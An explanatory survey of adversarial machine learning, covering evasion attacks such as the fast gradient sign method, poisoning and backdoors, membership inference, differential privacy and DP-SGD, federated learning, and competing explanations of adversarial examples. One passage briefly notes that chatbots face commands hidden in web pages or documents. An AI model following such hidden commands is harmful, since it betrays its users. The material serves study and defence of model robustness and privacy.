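# Adversarial vulnerability of AI systems and the effects of privacy-preserving training on robustness and transparency

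## What are adversarial attacks, private training and transparency?

Machine learning models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes them useful for tasks where nobody can write the rules, but it also exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a model give a wrong answer. Bad records in the training data can also cause wrong answers long after training has ended. By querying a model, an outsider can sometimes find out whose records its developers used to train it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

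Private training is a set of methods for protecting the personal information in training data. Some methods limit and obscure the influence of any one person's record on the model, while others keep the records hidden from the developer. All of them change the training process, so they may also change how easily an attacker can fool the model and how much anyone can find out about how it works. Research on privacy and research on robustness ran separately for years, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) still described the effect of private training on robustness as poorly understood.

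### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A neural network does this by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It produces a score for each label, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one. The label with the highest score is the model's answer, and the model's accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the developers held back from training.

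Training means finding parameters that give good answers. The loss measures how bad an answer is. It is close to zero when the right label has a score near one, and large when that score is near zero. Developers try to lower the average loss over the training examples, and they use the gradient to decide how to change the parameters. The gradient holds one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters and the gradient is (3, 4). Raising the first parameter by 0.01 would add about 0.03 to the loss, and raising the second by 0.01 would add about 0.04, so both should be lowered, the second by a little more. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite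 to that average.

The same calculation works on inputs. With the parameters fixed, anyone who has the model can compute how the loss would change if each pixel of an image became slightly brighter. Many of the best-known attacks use these numbers to choose pixel changes that make the model's answer worse.

### What attackers aim at and what they know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

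In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attacker starts from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly and looks for an x′ within distance r of x such that f(x′) differs from f(x). The distance may be the largest change to any one pixel or the overall length of the change, and results under one measure do not translate directly into the other. Many papers write the limit r as ε, which privacy researchers use for a different quantity. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when an attacker may change inputs within such a limit, so a robustness figure means little without r. Vassilev and colleagues mention known cases in which a vision system mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and in which changed inputs made autonomous vehicles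 swerve into oncoming lanes.

Poisoning attacks happen during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data or, where many parties train a model together, sends corrupted updates. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and some causes errors only on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with both training and use. They add a pattern, such as a small sticker, to mislabelled training images, and the model behaves normally until the same pattern appears in an input. Poisoning predates the current generation of AI, with attacks on computer worm detectors dating from 2006 and on spam filters from 2008.

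Privacy attacks extract information from a model's answers without changing them. The target may be the content of training records, an overall property of the dataset, or the model itself, which a competitor might want to copy. Chatbots and other generative models face all these attacks, as well as attacks through their instructions, including commands hidden in a web page or document the model processes.

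In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the results. Many attacks fall between the two, such as when the design is public but the parameters are secret. Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to a commercial service. Researchers still spend much of their effort on white-box attacks because a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything, including how the defence works, will also withstand one who knows less.

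### Membership inference

In membership inference, the privacy attack that matters most for what follows, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. This can do harm even when the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

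Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), carried out membership inference attacks on commercial services with only black-box access. Models tend to behave differently on examples from their training data, often with more confidence, and the attack exploits this difference. The attacker uses the same service to train several "shadow models" on similar data, and so knows which records went into each. The attacker then labels the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out" and uses them to train an attack model, which judges from the target model's output whether a record was in its training data. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, where random guessing would give 50%. The figure for Google was still 90% when the shadow models were trained on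 purely synthetic data. On hospital discharge records from Texas, accuracy was above 70%.

Large language models are harder to attack. The strongest attacks compare the target with many reference models, and training even one such model is expensive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems have. They measured success by the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over a suitable amount of text, gave values between about 0.55 and 0.70. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. For one small model, the value rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when it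 was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Some earlier papers reported about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues discount those results because the non-members in the tests were texts from after the model's training cut-off, so an attack could do well just by telling the texts apart by date. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still finds the signal hard to isolate, and attributes this to the scale of the training data and the overlap between texts inside and outside it.

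Withstanding a weak attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. As Cresswell points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), there could always be a stronger attack that succeeds. That is why a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack is useful.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is such a guarantee. It is a property of the procedure that produces a result, and it requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. The procedure must therefore involve randomness.

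A survey technique from the social sciences is a simple example of the principle. Each participant is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question and flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again, and answer yes for heads and no for tails. The probability of answering yes is then 3/4 for a person whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for a person whose true answer is no. A yes therefore doesn't prove that a person's true answer is yes, but the researcher can still estimate the true share of yeses in a large group by doubling the observed share and subtracting one half.

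The two probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4, differ by a factor of three, and differential privacy is a limit on factors of this kind. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the source of the private training method now in general use, define it as follows. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results,

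Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is zero, one record can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε. In the coin survey that factor is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Membership inference is the easiest way to see what this guarantee means for a person in the dataset. Suppose an attacker gives even odds that a record is in the training data, and then obtains the model. Let p be the probability that training with the record produces this exact model, and q the probability that training without it does. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should now assign membership a probability of p/(p + q). Since p is at most e^ε times q, this probability can never exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022)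 derives. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends the bound to any starting belief, showing that the odds of membership can grow by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest belief in membership, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | over 99.9% | 97% |

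The second number, δ, is an allowance for failure, roughly the probability that the ε limit does not hold. It must be tiny, because a procedure that publishes one random record out of n in full would satisfy the definition with δ at about 1/n. Abadi and colleagues therefore advise keeping δ below 1/n. Under the rule stated in *That which we call private* (2019), the share of members that an attack correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members, plus δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly identifies 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 8 and the same 1% rate, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so it does not constrain the attack.

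In theory, a budget of 8 guarantees almost nothing, yet companies deploy systems with ε of 7 and above, and these have stood up well to the best practical attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The definition of differential privacy covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every record in it except one. A realistic attacker might know only that the training set is a random half of some larger group, such as a hospital's patients. The paper proves that the same formula limits this attacker, but with a different number in place of ε. For one basic private procedure, on certain groups, that number was 75 times smaller, so with a budget of 7.5 the attacker can correctly guess whether a record was used at most 52.5% of the time. That procedure chooses one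 option from a finite list, which is very different from training a neural network, so the factor of 75 should not be applied to neural networks. The argument still explains how a large ε can go with good protection in practice, though there is no useful proof of that protection against a better-informed attacker.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) treats DP as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. This leaves out what a model reveals about people in general. If a medical model shows that a visible trait is associated with a disease, everyone with the trait is exposed, including people who never gave their data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this. The guarantee is also weaker for people who contribute several records if it applies to each record separately. Someone who contributed ten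 records, each covered at ε = 1, has a personal guarantee of only ε = 10.

### DP-SGD, step by step

The simplest way to make training private would be to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected that. Nobody can pin down how far one record may have shifted the parameters of a neural network, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, controls the influence of each record during training instead. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes it as ordinary SGD with two modifications, a bound on what any example contributes and a little added noise. One step runs like this, for a model with two parameters and a batch of two examples:

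1. Draw a random batch from the training data.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each example. Say they are (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4).
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) is too long, since its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. The other gradient has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, which gives (0.9, 0.4), and add random noise to the sum. The noise for each coordinate comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ times C, where σ is a setting that the developer chooses. With σ = 1 the draws might be −0.5 and 0.7, and the noisy sum (0.4, 1.1).
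5. Divide by the batch size to get (0.2, 0.55), and move the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

Clipping ensures that removing any record, however unusual, changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most C. The noise is on the same scale, so someone who sees the noisy sum cannot confidently tell whether the record was included. In a batch of two, as the example shows, the noise hides the signal. In a batch of thousands, the clipped gradients add up while the noise stays the same size, so their average direction remains detectable.

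Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the total depends heavily on the accounting method used to add it up. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general theorem available at the time gave a total of ε ≈ 9.34. Their own technique, the moments accountant, tracks the noise distribution in more detail and gave ε ≈ 1.26. Leaving δ aside, this lowers the ceiling on an attacker's certainty from 99.99% to 78%. A published ε is a proven upper bound, so a better proof can lower it even when the training run and the model stay the same.

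Privacy of this kind reduces accuracy, and surveys disagree about how much. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise often degrades performance significantly, and that results are very sensitive to the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate and batch size. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, in *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), call the typical loss minor, but considerably greater for under-represented groups. Clipping may explain this greater loss, since it shortens the long gradients produced by examples that the model predicts poorly, often because the training data contains few like them.

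The post-processing property of DP makes all this practical. No computation on a private result can weaken its guarantee, as long as the computation does not go back to the private data. This holds because any outcome of the later computation corresponds to some set of results from the private procedure, and the definition of DP already limits the probability of every such set. DP-SGD relies on this property at each step. Once the summed gradient is noisy, the algorithm can use it freely to update the model. The finished model is protected too, so its owner can publish the parameters or answer unlimited queries without spending more of the privacy budget. An explanation tool that searches the training set for similar cases would need its own budget, because it goes back to the original records.

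### Keeping data out of sight

Federated learning is another approach to privacy, named by McMahan, Moore and colleagues in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to use the text and photos on people's phones without collecting them. The data stay on each phone, which uses them to compute an update to a shared model. A central server then combines the updates.

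An update alone can reveal a lot about a user. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has parameters that belong to a single word, and their gradients are non-zero only if the user typed that word, so the update shows which words the user has recently typed. They propose secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. If two phones hold the values 5 and 9, for example, they can agree on a secret random number, such as 20, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. The server receives 25 and −11, and the sum is still 14. In the real protocol, every pair of phones shares such a mask, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock,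 so that each masked value looks completely random. If a phone drops out partway, the sum contains masks that no longer cancel, so the phones also share encrypted fragments of their secrets, which the remaining phones can use to help the server remove those masks.

The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones and less than doubles the amount of data they send. The server's workload is a tighter constraint because it grows with the square of the number of users. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes a working system, reports that this limits a group to hundreds of phones. The system then adds up the group totals in the ordinary way.

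Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. A hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company, which would run the calculations and return an encrypted result that only the hospital could read. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers can combine homomorphic encryption with federated learning to protect the model updates.

These techniques hide data only during training. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model may still leak its training data to people who query it, even if nobody could see those data during training. For example, a federated model may reveal a phone number it has memorised. To protect the finished model as well, developers have to add a method such as DP-SGD, which limits how much any single record can contribute to the model.

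### Two senses of transparency

Most statements of responsible AI principles include transparency, often alongside explainability. Sanderson and colleagues observe that developers sometimes use the two terms as synonyms, but the terms have different meanings. Transparency is openness about a system as a whole: what kind of algorithm it uses, which data went into it, how its developers trained it and how it performed in tests. Some definitions add that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.

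Explainability is the ability to say why a model gave a particular answer. A full explanation would set out all the arithmetic between input and output, but no person could make sense of that for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers settle for partial explanations. A common form is the attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the answer. On a photo, it may look like a heat map over the pixels. LIME, a widely used tool, gets its scores by fitting a much simpler model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to the one being explained. Partial explanations can be wrong even when they are clear and plausible. Faithfulness, which Cresswell and some other researchers call fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Cresswell notes that it can be lower for some groups of people than for others.

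A system can have one kind of transparency, disclosure or explainability, without the other. A bank might publish everything about the data and tests behind its credit model without knowing why the model turned down a particular applicant. Another bank might give every applicant reasons but keep its training data secret. Accountability needs disclosure, because nobody can assign responsibility for a fault without knowing who built the system, what data they used and how it performed in tests. It also needs explainability, because a person who contests a decision has to know the basis for that decision, which a description of the whole system does not provide.

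## Why can a tiny change to an input fool a model?

An image classifier that does well on test photos can fail on all of them after an attacker alters them slightly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photos in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. When an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice, accuracy falls to 0%.

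Random changes of that size do almost no harm, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. An adversarial example made against one model often fools other models trained separately. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker who cannot see inside a system develop an attack on a substitute model. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for these effects. The main proposed causes are the model's arithmetic, the geometry of the inputs, the training data and the way a network stores what it has learned, and more than one may contribute.

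### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes can fool deep networks because the networks are too close to linear. An early guess had been nearly the opposite, that the networks are too irregular and their outputs change sharply between similar inputs.

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and picks a label according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. With the weights written as w and the input as x, the score is w·x. If an attacker adds a change η, the new score is

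w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The shift, w·η, is the same for every image. If each input can change by at most r, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising inputs with positive weights by r and lowering inputs with negative weights by r, so that every product is positive. For n inputs whose weights have average size m, the shift is r × m × n, so it grows with the number of inputs even though r stays fixed.

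A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and r is 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), changing one input by r shifts the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 in the harmful direction shifts it by about 0.96. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be only about 0.017, because the typical size of a sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. Both attacks change every input by the same amount, but the aligned one has 55 times the effect. For a larger photo with 150,528 inputs, the factor would be 388.

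Neural networks are not linear, but developers build them from parts that behave almost linearly over short distances, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attacked networks as if they were linear, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

η = r × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation. With r = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it fooled one network on 89.4% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much. The error rate of a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

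The argument also implies that training on random noise should give little protection, because the expected effect of such noise on a score is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, the error rate was 17.9%.

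However, a large shift is harmful only if it is large compared with the original score, which is also a sum over thousands of inputs. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a linear model need not be vulnerable just because it has thousands of inputs. In its example, each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photo and is either nearly black, with every pixel within 0.1 of −1, or nearly white, with every pixel within 0.1 of +1. A linear classifier that averages the pixels still classifies these images correctly after any change of less than 0.9 to each pixel.

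Nakkiran then trained an 18-layer network, ResNet18, on 10,000 of these images, with one label in ten wrong. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change the network's answer on almost all test images. The network was still robust after one pass over the data but became fragile later, as it changed its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

Salvatore and colleagues raise a different problem with the linear argument. If a model were truly linear, the single-step attack would be the best possible. On real networks, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one do better, so the network's curvature must also matter. The linear argument explains how imperceptible changes can combine into a large one, but not why training leaves so many inputs so close to the decision boundary.

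### Rare mistakes that lie close to everything

A tiny change may be enough to cause a mistake simply because an input can be changed in so many directions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task in which the right answer is known for every point. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions.

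The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then used an attack that moved each point along its own sphere, so the right answer stayed the same. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The paper proves that this has to happen to any classifier that gets even a small share of the inner sphere wrong, however it works. If the share is μ and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

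Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ left in its upper tail. The arrangement that keeps mistakes furthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface ends within 12 degrees of the pole. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap has to reach to about 6 degrees from the equator to contain 1% of it. Almost every point is then near the cap.

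With μ = 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.10. Reducing μ to one in ten million raises the distance only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the distances they measured were close to the theoretical limit.

Adversarial examples were still avoidable here. A network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. With a million examples, it made no mistakes in tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that set the shape of its boundary were wrong. Even when the researchers started it from a perfect boundary, further training introduced mistakes. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, which fell while the worst-case loss rose.

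The proof depends on the shape of a sphere, and image classifiers do not seem to have reached a similar limit on robustness. Adversarial training makes them more robust but less accurate on ordinary photos, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. If standard classifiers were already as robust as their error rates allow, a model with more errors would have to be less robust. The sphere example shows that a model with near-perfect test accuracy can still have mistakes close to almost every input, but something else must keep the mistakes so close for photos.

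### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst possible change within r to every image. A model can use features that are useful but not robust to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can change those features to mislead it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, since either kind lowers the loss.

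A made-up example with two independent measurements shows why a good classifier might depend on a fragile measurement. The first measurement averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its positive-class average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first and 40 for the second. A typical positive case scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.13 makes the score negative, whereas the first would have to fall by more than 5 to have the same effect.

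The fragile measurement raises the classifier's accuracy from 84% with the first measurement alone to 98.7% with both. This example has only two inputs, so this kind of vulnerability does not depend on high dimension. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical model with the same structure, in which adversarial training makes the classifier treat steady measurements as if they were noisier, and so rely on them less.

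To find out whether real photos contain such patterns, they built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training photo, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Change the photo slightly until an ordinary trained classifier labels it a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the changed photo "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photos with correct labels.

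If adversarial changes were only glitches in the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing useful from them. The researchers chose the new class at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog "cat". Under the fixed rule, the visible content is misleading, because a network that learns to call dog shapes "cat" will get dogs wrong in the test.

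| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned something about real cats from pictures that, to a person, show other things.

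The researchers also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training photos. For each photo, they took an unrelated one and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same internal activity as the training photo in an adversarially trained network. The adjusted image therefore carried mainly the features that network uses. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy both with and without attacks. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness.

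Two replies tested how far the "wrong" labels experiment supports the theory. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test after training on the random-label set, so these traces explain at least part of that set's result. The same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for the theory, although it is lower than the random-label result.

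Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data, and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. A network trained on these examples got only 2.5% of ordinary test photos right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on examples from a standard attack. Some adversarial examples contain nothing another network can learn from, and Nakkiran concludes that "bugs" and features both exist. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, claiming only that useful, fragile patterns are one source of the problem and that repairing a model's other faults would not remove it.

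Later work refines the distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of parameters instead of patterns in the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are less strange than they look, because they respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but occur together with visible ones. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object. The difference also matters for explainability because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, no explanation of a model's answers can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on patterns they cannot see.

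### More features than dimensions

Networks may also be vulnerable because of how they store features, whether robust or not. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. The last internal layer of ResNet18 has 512 dimensions, for example, but the version for ImageNet, a large photo collection, has to compute scores for 1,000 classes from it. Networks store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

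The cost of superposition is interference. When a network reads feature j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_j is the strength of feature j itself and the sum runs over all other features i, each weighted by the overlap between its direction v_i and the direction v_j. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so the sum is small, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it. An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, raising every one of those by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to its reading, as much as the feature's own presence might. This is the linear argument again, applied inside the network.

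Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature occurs rarely, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. The researchers then trained similar networks adversarially to make them less vulnerable, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension.

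The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker because nobody knows which features a real network has learned or how to set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions trained against attacks of different sizes and look for signs of superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less overlap between features. This is an effect of robustness on a proxy for superposition, and whether superposition affects robustness remains untested in real networks. They also counted active features in the network's final stage. A multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through interference, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

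Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, though it should if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. They estimated how many dimensions a layer would need to store its features without interference, before and after adversarial training. This number rose to at most double on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. In a version a quarter as wide, the deep layers did not gain features.

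A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features in the same space. The two studies used different datasets, and one used reconstruction quality as its proxy while the other used a count. Bereska and colleagues advise using their counts only to compare networks measured in the same way. Even so, their results show that less superposition does not always mean more robustness.

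How features overlap may matter more than how many there are. Gorton and Lewis had noticed that their adversarially trained toy networks were more robust than the amount of superposition in them would predict. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined how features are arranged. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute the right answer after any change. The network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between class directions. The attacks that gradient methods found closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction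 gives about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

The same pattern appears in image classifiers, at least under compression. When an attack makes a network classify a truck as a car, it also changes the scores of unrelated classes, for example by lowering "horse" and raising "ship". In networks that compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 in networks with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones, so the evidence is strongest for poor classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability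 but not necessary.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It used toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for fragile patterns. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every run, while some ordinary networks kept all 100. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. But the design made that outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and a rough calculation from the published settings puts the permitted attack at about five times the size of a weak feature or more, enough to swamp any of them. Elimadi also tested only conditions in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. It is still unclear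 whether the same happens in networks trained on real photos, where Bereska and colleagues found that feature counts could rise.

### How much of the input space counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues instead study how many possible images a network would classify as, for example, a cat. For each class, they consider the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence exceeds 90%. They then use the participation ratio to estimate the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. If the variances along the different directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, and it is close to 1 if nearly all the variance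 is in one direction.

| Images | Estimated dimensions | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photos of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Images a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Images the most robust CIFAR-10 networks assign to one class | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Real ImageNet photos of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Images a standard ImageNet network assigns to one class | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

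CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, gave similar results. The set of images it matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every point in the space, so a small change can turn any dog photo into an image the network confidently calls a cat. Their example is an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If the ellipsoid has few dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to it is about 500, nearly the same as between two random points. If it has all 3,072, the average falls to about 50. But their formula also includes the ellipsoid's size, and a very small ellipsoid would be far from most points even if it had all 3,072 dimensions.

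The theory predicts that robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and that these sets should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust networks, people could recognise samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional sets as dogs, horses or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks look like noise.

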